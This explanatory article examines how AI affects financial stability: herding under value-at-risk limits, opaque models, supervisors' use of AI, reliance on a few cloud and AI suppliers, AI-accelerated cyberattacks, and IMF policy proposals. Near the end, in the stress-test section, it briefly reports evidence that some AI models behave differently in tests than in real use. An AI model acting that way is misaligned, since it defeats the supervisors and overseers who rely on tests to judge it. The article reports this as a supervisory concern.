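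A trading desk's holdings, called its trading book, may include thousands of options whose values depend on the same few share prices and interest rates, so positions that look unrelated can lose money together. AI can help risk managers find these shared weaknesses. Adrian also expects it to turn risk reviews that once took days into continuous ones, so a firm could spot a dangerous position while the desk is still building it.

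It is hard to tell how far firms have got with this. In February 2026, Machado said more than 85% of large banks under European supervision used AI, but that figure covers any use of AI. French financial firms described 106 uses in detail to the AMF, and 83% were internal tools, such as translation and summaries, with no specific link to financial activities. Bank of Canada surveys of risk managers suggest AI supports their decisions but has not replaced them, according to Investment Executive's *Bank of Canada expects limited job losses in AI transformation*.

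### How one firm's protection can hurt the market

Risk managers also set limits, and a sensible limit for one firm can cause trouble when many firms have the same one. A common kind uses value at risk, a loss that a firm should exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in a hundred. If daily price changes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), that loss is

value at risk = 2.33 × daily volatility × amount held,

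where daily volatility is the standard deviation of the price change in a day. The multiplier is 2.33 because a normally distributed price falls by more than 2.33 standard deviations about one day in a hundred. Real markets have more extreme days than the bell curve allows for, and value at risk gives no idea of how large the loss will be on the hundredth day.

Suppose a firm limits its value at risk to $2.33m. (The example is invented, and Adrian doesn't discuss value at risk.) The amount it can hold then depends entirely on its volatility forecast:

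| Forecast daily volatility | One firm can hold | Ten such firms can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $200m | $2bn |
| 1% | $100m | $1bn |
| 2% | $50m | $500m |

If the forecast rises from 1% to 2%, a firm at its limit must sell $50m. That is reasonable, since the same holding has become twice as risky. But if ten such firms share the forecast, they must sell $500m in total. The buyers in the earlier example, who could absorb $1m a minute, would need more than a trading day to take it. If the firms all tried to sell within an hour, those buyers could take only $60m near the current price. The forced selling could raise volatility further and tighten the limits again.

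Calm markets make the problem worse. Firms that filled their limits when volatility was 0.5% would have to sell $1.5bn if it rose to 2%, three times as much as firms that started from 1%. The limit is therefore procyclical, letting firms buy more when markets are calm and making them sell when markets are volatile.

None of this needs AI. Banks were using value at risk in the 1990s, and a spreadsheet can calculate it. Shared forecasts also predate AI, because firms that apply the same formula to the same past prices get the same answer.

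AI can speed up the selling. If each of the ten firms revised its forecast once a week, two of them each day, they would sell $100m a day for five days, about a quarter of what the buyers could absorb. If they updated their forecasts continuously, they might all sell within minutes. AI could also make forecasts more alike if firms rent the same model. The Bank of Canada's governor gave Canadian politicians a broader warning, published on openparliament.ca, that firms could all end up using the same products and making the same transactions at once.

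AI might instead make the forecasts more varied. If only five of the ten firms doubled their forecasts, total sales would fall to $250m. A better model might also detect trouble sooner and raise its forecast in steps, from 1% to 1.25%, then 1.6%, then 2%. Each firm would still sell $50m, but in three parts, giving the market time to absorb each one. The benefit disappears if all the steps come within an hour, or if a false alarm makes the ten firms sell.

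Real firms usually have more slack than these. Many hold less than their limits allow, and a senior manager can grant an exception for a day or two. A firm that lets software enforce its limits automatically would lose the option of a temporary exception, but it would also be safer from a trader who persuades the manager to grant too many.

### Why a firm may not understand its own model

When a volatility forecast doubles, the risk manager will want to know why. If the forecast came from a traditional formula, the reason is that recent price moves were larger, but a machine-learning model's forecast may have no explanation that short. The same is true when such a model rejects a loan application. Developers choose the data and the training method, but the training process sets the numbers inside the model. The developers judge the model mainly by how well it predicts, and pay less attention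 to how it produces its predictions.

Such a model is harder to explain under market stress, because its inputs take values with few precedents in the data. Tests on ordinary days are therefore a poor guide to how it will behave under stress. Trading models are harder still to explain because their own orders move the prices they read next. To explain a single sale, the firm would need to know which version of the model was running and what data it had at that moment. Even then, part of the explanation would lie in other firms' models, which the firm can't see.

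The best-known tools for explaining a model's predictions are Shapley values and LIME. Shapley values divide a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model's volatility forecast is normally 1% but is 2% today, when the news is bad and trading volume is high. Bad news alone would have raised it to only 1.1%, and so would high volume alone. The method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Bad news adds 0.1 percentage points if it comes first and 0.9 if it comes after volume, so its average is 0.5, and volume's is the same.

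The two shares add up to the whole rise, but a risk manager could easily conclude that half the rise would have disappeared without the bad news, when nearly all of it would have. The tool is still useful because it correctly identifies the two inputs that mattered, and it could reveal, for example, that a model depends on a faulty data feed.

LIME makes many small changes to the inputs and fits a simple formula to the model's answers. The formula may describe the model well near the case in question and badly further away, so an explanation that staff checked in calm markets may not hold in a crisis. There is also no known correct explanation to compare the result with, as Global Relay notes. A language model can generate an explanation of its answer in plain English, but that explanation can also be wrong.

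In the French survey, two-thirds of firms rated their models as highly explainable, while nearly a third rated explainability as insufficient or poor. This is weak evidence about trading and risk models because the firms were judging themselves and mostly described office tools.

Opacity also slows down official investigations. US regulators did not publish their reconstruction of the May 2010 flash crash until September, even though the large selling program at its centre followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence. A learned strategy has no such rule, so investigators would have to rerun the model under different conditions and infer what it was responding to.

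If firms are selling because they have hit their risk limits, central bank lending might calm the market, but it could keep failing firms alive if they are selling because they have discovered real losses. During a crisis, the authorities have hours at most to work out which is happening, and this is harder if the firms themselves don't know why their models are selling. The Financial Stability Board found in October 2025 that authorities still had too little data to monitor market correlations and model governance well, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025).

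At Sintra, Adrian said supervisors need to understand models well enough to judge whether a firm's controls are sound and whether the firm would hold up under stress, but he did not ask for complete transparency. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, was stricter in 2001, when it was planning to let banks use their own estimates of borrowers' default risk to calculate their capital requirements. It warned that a "black box" that a bank's staff did not understand well could not inspire confidence in those estimates.

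*Managing explanations* argues for relaxing this a little. An opaque model that predicts better could help a bank manage its risks, so a ban might make the bank less safe. The paper suggests that supervisors could allow such models for some risks only, or set a floor below which the calculated capital can't fall. In the value-at-risk example, a floor requiring the ten firms to assume volatility of at least 1% would have stopped them from building up $200m each in calm markets, however low their models' estimates were. International guidance for insurers offers another compromise, in which a firm makes its decisions with a simple model and uses the complex one only to challenge the results.

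### What supervisors do with AI

Supervisors have to oversee all this with limited staff, and many now use AI themselves. In his July post, Adrian cited authorities, such as those of France and Germany, that search market data for anomalies, and central banks that use software to read text.

France's market regulator, the AMF, has run AI on its market surveillance platform since 2019. Some of it uses clustering, which groups similar trading records so that unusual ones stand out. The AMF says this finds anomalies that its older algorithms missed. It also halved the number of false alarms for certain kinds of market abuse. If the old system raised 1,000 alerts, of which 50 were real, halving the 950 false ones would leave 525 alerts and raise the share that are real from 5% to nearly 10%. This saves investigators a great deal of time, but the drop in false alarms doesn't show how much abuse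 triggers no alert.

Mark Branson, head of the German financial regulator BaFin, said that its system for analysing market abuse had become more accurate (Sims, 2025, *German financial watchdog*, Reuters). BaFin staff have also used a newer in-house AI platform since April 2025 to search and summarise documents. But in an interview BaFin published that August, an executive described detecting price manipulation on this platform as something for the future (BaFin, 2025).

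Central banks search derivatives records for mistakes as well as signs of danger or wrongdoing, often with a method called an isolation forest. The software repeatedly splits the records at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each one from the rest. If somebody has entered a $5m contract as $5bn, almost any split by size will separate it. Experts then check the suspicious records, and their corrections improve the software. This helps supervisors, who can't measure risk with bad data, but it is far from an early warning of a crash.

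The text tools mainly help supervisors find information. The European Central Bank's (ECB's) Athena searches millions of pages and summarises them with links to the sources, and the Federal Reserve's LEX finds relevant passages across millions of files. The ECB also has Delphi, which combines market indicators with social media posts to show risks building up at individual banks. *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking* (Chapman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bank of Canada staff have used language processing on company earnings calls to estimate slack in the economy. The Bank also has a working AI system that looks for anomalies in the data that financial firms must submit.

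Supervisors' use of AI is growing quickly from a low base. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 42 authorities on generative AI in supervision. Of these, 32 were at least experimenting with it, but only 12 were using it, and one had a tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process. A year later, about three-quarters of the 35 institutions in Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* used some form of AI in supervision, up from 24% in the previous survey. The sample is small and may have changed between the two years. In Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026*, the most common uses were summarising and preparing documents, while 46% used AI to analyse data.

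### When supervisors trust the output too much

Adrian warns that supervisors who rely too heavily on automated outputs can develop blind spots, especially when the systems work poorly under stress. Suppose software sorts 1,000 bank documents and flags 50 for staff to read. If it was trained on past problems, it may miss a new kind, and nobody reads the other 950. The software is then retrained on what staff found in the 50, which doesn't include the problems it missed. Lenders have the same difficulty because they don't find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

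Supervisors can check for this by reading a random sample of the unflagged documents. If 19 of the 950 contain a serious problem, a sample of 50 has about a 65% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has about a 96% chance. The larger sample would require three times as much reading as the flagged documents, a heavy burden for an authority that bought the software to save time.

Financial crises are especially hard for such software to learn from. The BIS points out that they are rare and that each is different, so models that need a lot of data have little to use. An ECB study did find that an AI system detected higher risk before several major geopolitical and economic disruptions, according to Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks*. To judge whether supervisors could act on such warnings, one would also need to know how often the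 system raised false alarms. The ECB wants these tools to complement human expertise and stress tests.

Banks' own use of AI could make risks even harder for supervisors to see. Banks increasingly use AI to draft their submissions to supervisors, who increasingly use it to review them. Machado (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and supervision*, worries that the real risks could stay hidden while one AI system assesses text written by another. He recommends sampling the raw data, comparing a bank's account with independent indicators and questioning anything that looks too neat. He also fears that staff who routinely accept AI output will lose the ability to challenge it.

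Supervisors have difficulty hiring people who can challenge a bank's AI model. Nearly nine in ten of the 52 central banks in a 2024 survey cited by the BIS said recruitment had become harder, above all for technology jobs such as cyber security and AI. Private firms compete for the same people, and some central banks can hire only citizens or those who pass a civil-service exam. Adrian thinks the shortage is worst in emerging markets and suggests that supervisors may need help from specialised outside institutions. Prenio found no marked difference between advanced and emerging economies in how many authorities were trying generative AI, but summarising a report with a chatbot takes much less skill than finding the flaw in a bank's trading model.

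These weaknesses are the reason for the principle that AI should, in Adrian's words, "augment supervisory judgment, not replace it". The ECB's tool for vetting bank directors, for example, translates the questionnaires that banks submit and highlights relevant passages, but a supervisor makes the decision. An authority can formally follow the principle while its officials approve whatever the software suggests. A better test would be to record how often staff overrule the software and how often they turn out to be right. If they almost never overrule it, either the software is excellent or staff aren't really checking its suggestions, and the authority would need an independent review of some cases to find out which.

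## Dependence on a few providers, and cyberattacks

Financial firms can also get into trouble at the same time without making similar trades or loans. Two banks with different models and customers will both stop working if they rent computing from the same company and its data centre fails. Cyberattacks can also spread through software or suppliers that many firms share.

### How one failure reaches many firms

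A fault in part of a large cloud company's network could disable the fraud software of a bank that has never dealt with that company. The bank might have bought the software from a small specialist firm, which rents an AI model from a developer, which runs the model on the cloud company's computers. Because the software checks every payment before it leaves, the bank would have to either hold its payments or send them unchecked. If it held them, other banks would be left waiting for money they were counting on. An exchange that used the same cloud to watch for abnormal trading would have to either halt the market or run it without that monitoring.

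The bank signed a contract only with the software firm. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) points out that financial firms have to consider their dependence on AI developers even when they buy from another company. But a bank that traced its own chain of suppliers to the cloud company still wouldn't learn how many other banks rely on that company, because that information is in the other banks' contracts.

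The bank also has little reason to find out. The table uses invented figures to compare ten banks that each use a different supplier, down one day in 100, with ten banks that share one more reliable supplier, down one day in 1,000. In this example, the separate suppliers fail independently.

| On any given day | Ten separate suppliers | One shared, better supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular bank is down | 1% | 0.1% |
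| Chance that at least one bank is down | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| Chance that at least five banks are down | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Each bank is right to switch to the better supplier, because this cuts its own outages by nine-tenths. But once all ten have switched, they all stop on the same day about once in four years of trading, which was practically impossible before. When one bank is down, customers can often pay with another bank's card and other firms can route business around it, but they can't do that when all ten are down.

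In February 2025, an outage hit TARGET, the group of systems through which euro-area banks settle large payments and securities trades. A technical fault interrupted the Bank of England's equivalent in 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF Note published in June, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) cite both episodes as evidence that operational problems can spill into core markets. But central banks run these systems themselves, so neither episode shows how a commercial supplier's failure would spread, and the Note doesn't link either of them to AI.

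### How concentrated the suppliers are

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published the results of their 2026 survey of AI in British finance on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and the three largest suppliers of cloud and computing accounted for 79% of the relationships those firms reported. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the top three suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of relationships for cloud, 44% for AI models and 33% for data. The regulators warn that different firms answered in each round, so the rise from 73% to 79% may not mean much.

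Firms are also buying more of their AI from outside. External suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 survey, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that the share rose from 35% to 53% among systems that firms rated as highly important. Only about 7% of all systems had that rating.

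In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's global survey, which covers a different group of firms that are probably keener on AI, OpenAI supplied models to 76% of firms, Google to 57%, Anthropic to 35% and DeepSeek to 15%. These shares add up to 183%, so the average firm used nearly two of the four. A firm with two developers could in principle switch if one fails, but it may use them for different jobs, and it would have to test the replacement before trusting it with payments. Both developers might also depend on the same cloud company, since the top three served more than 80% of the surveyed firms.

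None of these percentages measures how badly an outage would hurt a firm. A bank that uses OpenAI to summarise meetings counts the same as one that uses it to screen payments. Of the 105 firms that answered the British survey's detailed questions, 80% had AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes within the next year. At present, losing an AI model would probably slow down a typical firm's staff rather than stop the firm altogether, as losing its cloud could.

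Wraight reports that 40% of firms rate their dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expect to within one to three years. Only 24% said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built themselves. Instead, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and on contracts, which may entitle a bank to compensation after an outage but can't keep payments moving during it.

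### Which suppliers the EU and the UK oversee

Adrian writes that several authorities, including the European Central Bank and the Bank of England, have extended their rules to critical outside suppliers, "including AI and cloud vendors". The rules do allow this, but by early December 2026 neither the EU nor the UK had put a specialist AI developer under direct oversight:

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
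| Legal basis | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 |
| Who chooses the suppliers | The EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities | The Treasury |
| Critical suppliers so far | 19, all since November 2025 | 4 since July 2026, 5 more in November |
| Specialist AI developers | None | None |

Each financial firm sees only its own technology contracts, but EU authorities can build a wider picture from the registers of these contracts that firms must keep. They collected the data in the registers, then assessed how important each supplier was to the system, whether firms used it for essential work and whether they could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The resulting list of critical suppliers includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM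 and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) adds that the list also includes data centre and network companies.

A lead overseer can demand information from these companies, inspect them, recommend changes and, in some circumstances, fine them. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers were likely to qualify in future. Business Quarter reports that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable.

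The UK Treasury first designated the local or European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. The second group consists of BlackRock, Bloomberg, the payments companies Bottomline and Form3, and the technology firm Broadridge (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Designated suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They must also test their resilience and assess themselves regularly, according to Tech Monitor. Regulators can make and enforce rules for them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Banks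 remain responsible for managing the suppliers they choose.

British regulators oversee only the resilience of specific services, which leaves out much of what Adrian fears. BlackRock, for example, provides other financial institutions with investment management technology through its Aladdin platform. The regulators can check that such a service would survive a power cut, but it would not be a failure of resilience if the service stayed online and gave a hundred firms the same faulty signal to sell. Because oversight covers only specific services, the AI models of a company listed as a cloud supplier are not necessarily covered.

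Regulators are also limited because many of the suppliers are American. Some EU subsidiaries are on the EU's list, but control over the cloud companies could still be limited, according to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026). British and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on oversight. This should help when one company's fault affects both the UK and the EU, but it does not extend either side's powers to head offices in the United States.

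The British system also took a long time to set up. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had monitored the risk from cloud companies since 2018 and concluded in 2021 that the risk could grow without direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). The first suppliers came under oversight five years later. OpenAI took less time than that to go from releasing ChatGPT to supplying three-quarters of the firms in the Cambridge survey.

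### How regulation can add to concentration

Adrian warns that regulators could deepen firms' dependence on a few suppliers, but he gives no example. Thorough safety reviews could have this effect because they cost small suppliers more per client. If a review costs $5m, a supplier with 1,000 clients spends $5,000 per client, while one with 20 clients spends $250,000. The smaller supplier has to charge more or leave the market. Even if prices were the same, a bank manager would find it easier to defend choosing a supplier that regulators already know if something went wrong.

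Regulators put companies on the British and EU lists because a failure at one of them would do so much damage, not to approve them as suppliers. The FCA stresses that oversight is not the same as authorisation. But banks may well treat a listing as an endorsement, which could be one reason AI companies are interested in joining the EU's system.

Sharing a supplier involves a trade-off, because a well-examined supplier may fail less often. In the invented example above, the shared supplier was ten times as reliable as the separate ones. Whether that makes the system safer depends on how quickly the harm grows as more banks fail at once. If ten banks failing together does ten times the harm of one, the shared supplier is far better. If the harm rises with the square of the number of banks, so that ten do 100 times the harm of one, the average daily harm is about the same, at 0.11 for the ten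 suppliers and 0.10 for the shared one (counting one bank's outage as 1). If the harm rises faster than that, the separate suppliers are safer.

Nobody knows how quickly the harm rises in practice as more banks lose the same service at once, and the rate probably differs between services. Ten banks can lose a meeting-summary tool on the same day without anyone outside noticing, so they have little reason to avoid sharing the best supplier. For software that checks or sends payments, an outage at all ten banks at once could be much worse than ten separate outages.

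Regulators can also examine the big suppliers while making it easier for firms to use more than one. Form3 runs its payment service across several cloud companies at once, so it should keep working if one fails. Two independent suppliers that are each down one day in 100 would both be down only one day in 10,000. Using several suppliers costs more, and it protects a bank only against outages. Ross and colleagues found that AI models from different companies traded about as similarly as models from the same company, so a second supplier might not stop banks from selling together.

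### How a cyberattack could lead to forced sales

An attack on one bank can leave another short of cash. Suppose Bank A takes its payment systems offline after an intrusion. Bank B was expecting $400m from A by noon and has to pay $450m to others by three o'clock, but has only $150m in cash. Without A's payment, B is $300m short. Lenders can't tell whether A will be back tomorrow or whether B has the same weakness, so they offer only $200m. B has to sell $100m of bonds that afternoon.

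If the market can absorb $1m a minute, as in the earlier examples, B can just about do this without moving the price much. But if ten banks are in the same position, they must sell $1bn, which would take more than two and a half trading days. Prices fall, so clearinghouses demand more margin, the collateral that covers possible losses. Firms then need even more cash. A central bank can break the cycle by lending against the bonds, if its own payment system is working.

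Adrian and colleagues list most of these steps, from payment disruption to funding stress, margin calls and fire sales, among the effects that cyber exercises should simulate. They do not describe a past attack that set off the whole sequence. Presumably, in most attacks the affected firm recovers or its trading partners have enough cash to wait. The full sequence is more likely when an attack lasts for days or hits several large firms at once.

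AI could make simultaneous attacks more common. The IMF's warning focuses less on new kinds of attack than on how quickly AI can find weaknesses in software that many firms use. This problem differs slightly from relying on the same supplier, because two banks with no supplier in common may still run the same operating system or open-source code, and a flaw in it exposes both.

The speed of attackers matters because firms take time to install fixes. Suppose 200 firms use a program with a serious flaw, and each day a tenth of those still exposed install the fix. If attackers need 30 days to exploit the flaw, only about eight firms are still exposed by then. If they need two days, 162 are, so the same flaw threatens most of the industry rather than a few slow firms.

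The IMF Note illustrates the change with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. In testing, the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to find such flaws. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers' models are likely to acquire it too.

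Withholding one model therefore helps only for a limited time. By late November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted further progress in AI agents and in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. As a result, the Bank considers cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. In the 2026 survey, 57% of British firms rated the present risk of large-scale AI-related cyber threats as high or severe, and 80% expected that level of risk within one to three years, DIGIT reports. These figures are opinions rather than counts of attacks, but the respondents are the people who have to deal with attacks.

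### AI as a defence

A defender with the same model can find a flaw first and fix it. In the example of the 200 firms, if AI helped half of the exposed firms install the fix each day instead of a tenth, 50 would still be exposed after two days instead of 162. To get back to about eight, nearly 80% of the exposed firms would have to install it each day. Faster defence helps, but defenders would have to speed up a great deal to offset such a large gain for attackers.

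AI is already useful in other parts of cyber defence. According to Adrian and colleagues, it can spot unusual behaviour on a network, detect when criminals have taken over a customer's account and help staff decide which alerts to deal with first. During an attack, it can isolate affected computers when people can't react fast enough. The security company CrowdStrike, cited in the Note, found that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from their initial point of entry to other parts of a network.

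Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can examine their own code and systems openly, while an attacker usually has to work from outside. AI is also less effective against custom-built software, which the IMF authors think gives some protection to banks that use such software. But a defender has to fix every serious flaw, and an attacker may need only one. After a flaw is found, someone still has to write the repair, check that it doesn't break the bank's other systems and install it. The IMF authors conclude that AI may tilt the balance towards attackers, but they don't claim to have measured this.

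Central banks are also trying to use AI for defence, but the BIS survey Adrian cites is stronger evidence that they are interested in it than that it protects them. He doesn't say how many central banks were surveyed, or how many already use generative AI against attacks and how many only plan to. The central banks recognised that the same tools strengthen attackers. Adrian also says that Japanese authorities have worked with major financial institutions to assess how ready they are for AI-driven attacks, and that the Group of Seven large economies treats such attacks as a shared weakness that needs a coordinated response.

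Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected technology and financial companies access to Mythos for defensive work, but the IMF authors worry that such tools could stay with a few firms in a few countries. Banks in emerging markets rely on much of the same global software as banks in New York, but often have fewer specialists to install fixes, and their smaller local suppliers can take longer to produce them. A bank also doesn't bear the full cost of an attack that spreads from its systems to other banks, so it may spend less on security than would be best for the financial system.

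A well-protected bank still can't fully control what happens at its suppliers. The IMF authors want firms to divide up their networks so that an intruder who gets into one part can't reach the rest. This limits the damage from a break-in at a single bank, but not from one at a cloud company that serves fifty banks. If those banks also run their AI defences on that cloud, one outage could disable both their ordinary systems and the tools that protect them.

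## What the IMF asks central banks to do about AI in markets

In the July post, Adrian asks central banks and supervisors to monitor AI-driven strategies more closely, map which ones might trade alike, and collect better data on AI use and exposures. He also asks them to press for more openness about how firms use key models, and to run stress tests that capture AI's speed and interactions. A stress test estimates how firms or markets would fare in a severe hypothetical shock. These measures would help authorities detect risks early, but they wouldn't stop a wave of selling once it had begun.

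### Monitoring and mapping

Adrian doesn't say what closer monitoring would involve. *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets* (Lim, Singh and Stobo, 2025), an IMF technical note for securities regulators that presents its authors' own views, suggests several measures. These include tracking, daily or weekly, the share of orders that comes from algorithms and the number of orders traders place or cancel for each completed trade. Asset managers would report every quarter how much money their AI models manage. Firms would report every month on AI failures and on each time a safety limit stopped a system.

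Supervisors could use these figures to see that trading programs are withdrawing from a market, but usually too late to help in a flash crash. Lim and colleagues recount how a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of wrong orders in 2012 and lost $440m within 45 minutes. A supervisor who gets the data the next morning can learn from such an episode but not stop it. Monitoring is more useful for detecting slow changes, such as one type of strategy growing from 2% to 20% of a market's trading over a year.

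Mapping correlations deals with herding. A central bank would need every large firm's trades, with times and amounts, but it wouldn't have to compare each pair of firms. The earlier formula used the correlation between funds' orders to work out their typical net order, so a supervisor can add up the orders each day and work backwards. If V is the variance of the daily total for N funds with a typical order of s, the average correlation is

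r = (V/(N·s²) − 1)/(N − 1).

This gives r for the days in the sample, which may be far lower than r in a crisis. Suppose one fund buys shares that have been rising and another buys shares that look cheap. Their trades are unrelated on most days, but both funds automatically sell after losing 5%. A central bank should ask for a map of loss limits as well as a map of past trades, because the trades alone would make the funds look independent even though they could sell together.

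A single firm can't draw either map because it doesn't have its rivals' data. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar point from a group of firms and outside experts, whose views are not official policy. The group said that some problems could spread within minutes of a supplier's failure, but that errors shared by many firms might build up slowly and become visible only when someone compares the firms.

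### Data on AI use, exposures and models

A central bank needs data on both adoption (which firms use AI and for what) and exposures (how much money is at stake). This is because one fund that lets AI manage $10bn of borrowed money could do more damage than fifty that use it to summarise research.

The Bank of England's 2026 survey mostly covers adoption, and it found that only 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions by itself. That is reassuring about some of the biggest firms, but it could change quickly, and the Bank runs its survey every two years. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, cited an estimate that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling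 about every four months. At that rate, it would increase 64-fold between surveys.

To make models more transparent, a regulator could require each firm to list its important models, along with each one's purpose, data, supplier and conditions for being stopped. Lim and colleagues report that India's securities regulator has made firms report their AI systems since 2019 and that China keeps a register of algorithms. If a register showed that thirty funds had rented the same model and fed it the same news service, supervisors would know where to look for herding. They would still miss some herding, because models from different companies also traded alike in the experiment by Ross and colleagues.

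Publishing too much about a model could make the problem worse. Rivals could copy a successful model, which would make strategies more similar, or they could coordinate more easily without an agreement. Lim and colleagues therefore want firms to disclose their models' assumptions, results and risks, but not their designs.

### Testing firms together

A conventional stress test applies the same shock to each firm and calculates whether the firm would survive. It can miss the harm that firms do to one another by selling assets.

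In an invented example, ten firms each own $100m of the same shares, bought with $12m of their own capital and $88m of borrowed money. Each must keep capital of at least 10% of its holdings. The shares fall by 4%, which leaves each firm with $8m of capital and $96m of shares, a ratio of 8.3%. To get back to 10%, each firm has to sell $16m of shares and use the money to repay debt. In the example, every $100m of sales lowers the price by a further 1%.

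If the central bank tests one firm alone, its $16m sale lowers the price by only 0.16%. The firm sells a little more and stops. If all ten react, they sell $160m and the price drops by another 1.6%. Each firm loses $1.3m on the shares it still has, falls below 10% again and sells another $11.5m, and so on until the sales die out:

| Result for each firm | Tested alone | All ten tested together |
|---|---|---|
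| Shares sold | $17m | $42m |
| Total fall in price | 4.2% | 8% |
| Capital left, out of $12m | $7.9m | $5.1m |

The test would account for AI's speed by changing how much sales lower the price. If firms sold too quickly for buyers to keep up, so that every $100m of sales lowered the price by 2%, the total fall would be about 18% and each firm would have only $1.1m of capital left. The result depends heavily on this price effect, which nobody can measure well before a crisis.

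To run such a test on real firms, a central bank describes a shock and asks each firm what it would buy or sell. It then works out new prices from the answers and sends those prices to the firms for another round. The Bank of England has run multi-round exercises like this, and Breeden thinks AI makes them more important. If software makes a firm's trading decisions, the central bank could run the scenario on a copy of it instead of asking managers to guess what it would do. But the firm might retrain the model a month later, and Breeden pointed to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use.

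### Why buffers remain central

Adrian calls better monitoring and data "important complements" to capital and liquidity buffers, which he says will remain central to financial resilience. He doesn't explain why, but the stress-test example suggests a reason. If each firm had started with $16m of capital instead of $12m, the 4% fall would have left it with a ratio of 12.5%. No firm would have had to sell, and the fall would have stopped at 4%. A liquidity buffer similarly lets a firm that suddenly needs cash use its reserves instead of selling shares.

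Buffers also work even if no one predicts the cause of the shock. The extra $4m would have protected each firm just as well if human traders, a cyberattack or a war had caused the 4% fall. Monitoring helps only if supervisors look for the right danger and act in time.

However, a firm must be free to use its buffer. If regulators required a ratio of 14% at all times, a firm at 12.5% would have to sell about $10m of shares, however much capital it had started with. Reported capital can also be misleading. Danielsson and Uthemann note that some of the banks that seemed best capitalized before 2008 failed because their capital turned out to be illusory or too small. Bank capital rules don't apply to hedge funds and other nonbanks, so IMF staff argued in 2024 for stronger liquidity buffers at those firms too.

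### The 2024 chapter's more concrete list

IMF staff made more specific proposals in their 2024 chapter than Adrian did in July. They wanted authorities and exchanges to check whether circuit breakers still suited AI-driven markets, review margin requirements, identify large traders and prepare measures for markets without a central exchange. The July post contains none of these proposals, although Adrian discussed circuit breakers at Sintra.

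A circuit breaker halts trading on an exchange when prices fall by a set amount from a reference, such as the previous day's close. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally halts all share trading for 15 minutes. Investors can use the pause to check the news, raise cash and place orders to buy. Exchanges often reopen with an auction that sets a single price. A halt works best when prices have fallen because buyers withdrew, as they had before the five-second pause in May 2010. If prices fell because of bad news that is true, they will probably keep falling after the halt.

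A badly designed circuit breaker can speed up a fall, because investors rush to sell before trading halts. Suppose trading halts when the market has fallen 7%, and it is already down 6%. Ten funds each planned to sell $10m over the next two hours, which buyers could absorb at $1m a minute. The funds now fear that a halt will trap them, so they all try to sell within five minutes, when buyers can take only $5m. Their selling pushes prices down far enough to trigger the halt. Software that constantly estimates the chance of a halt could start the rush sooner.

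China had this problem in January 2016, when a new rule halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The limits were so close together that investors had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. The market closed early on two of the year's first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule.

AI makes it harder to choose the limits. If prices can fall 5% in ten seconds, a rule based on the average price over several minutes will react too late, while a more sensitive rule will interrupt trading on days when nothing is wrong. IMF staff suggested testing algorithms in controlled conditions to see how they behave in extreme circumstances. Danielsson and Uthemann consider a kill switch for a single program riskier than a market-wide halt, because it could leave trades unfinished and nobody can be sure how the other AI systems would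 respond.

Margin rules matter because a margin call can force a trader to sell. A trader in futures or other derivatives pays variation margin to cover past losses and initial margin as a cushion against future ones. Suppose a clearinghouse sets initial margin at three times the forecast daily volatility. For a $100m contract, that is $3m when volatility is 1%. If the price then falls by 4% and the forecast doubles to 2%, the trader owes $4m for the loss and another $3m in initial margin. If the clearinghouse had always assumed volatility of at least 1.5%, the trader would already have deposited $4.5m and would owe $5.5m that day instead of $7m.

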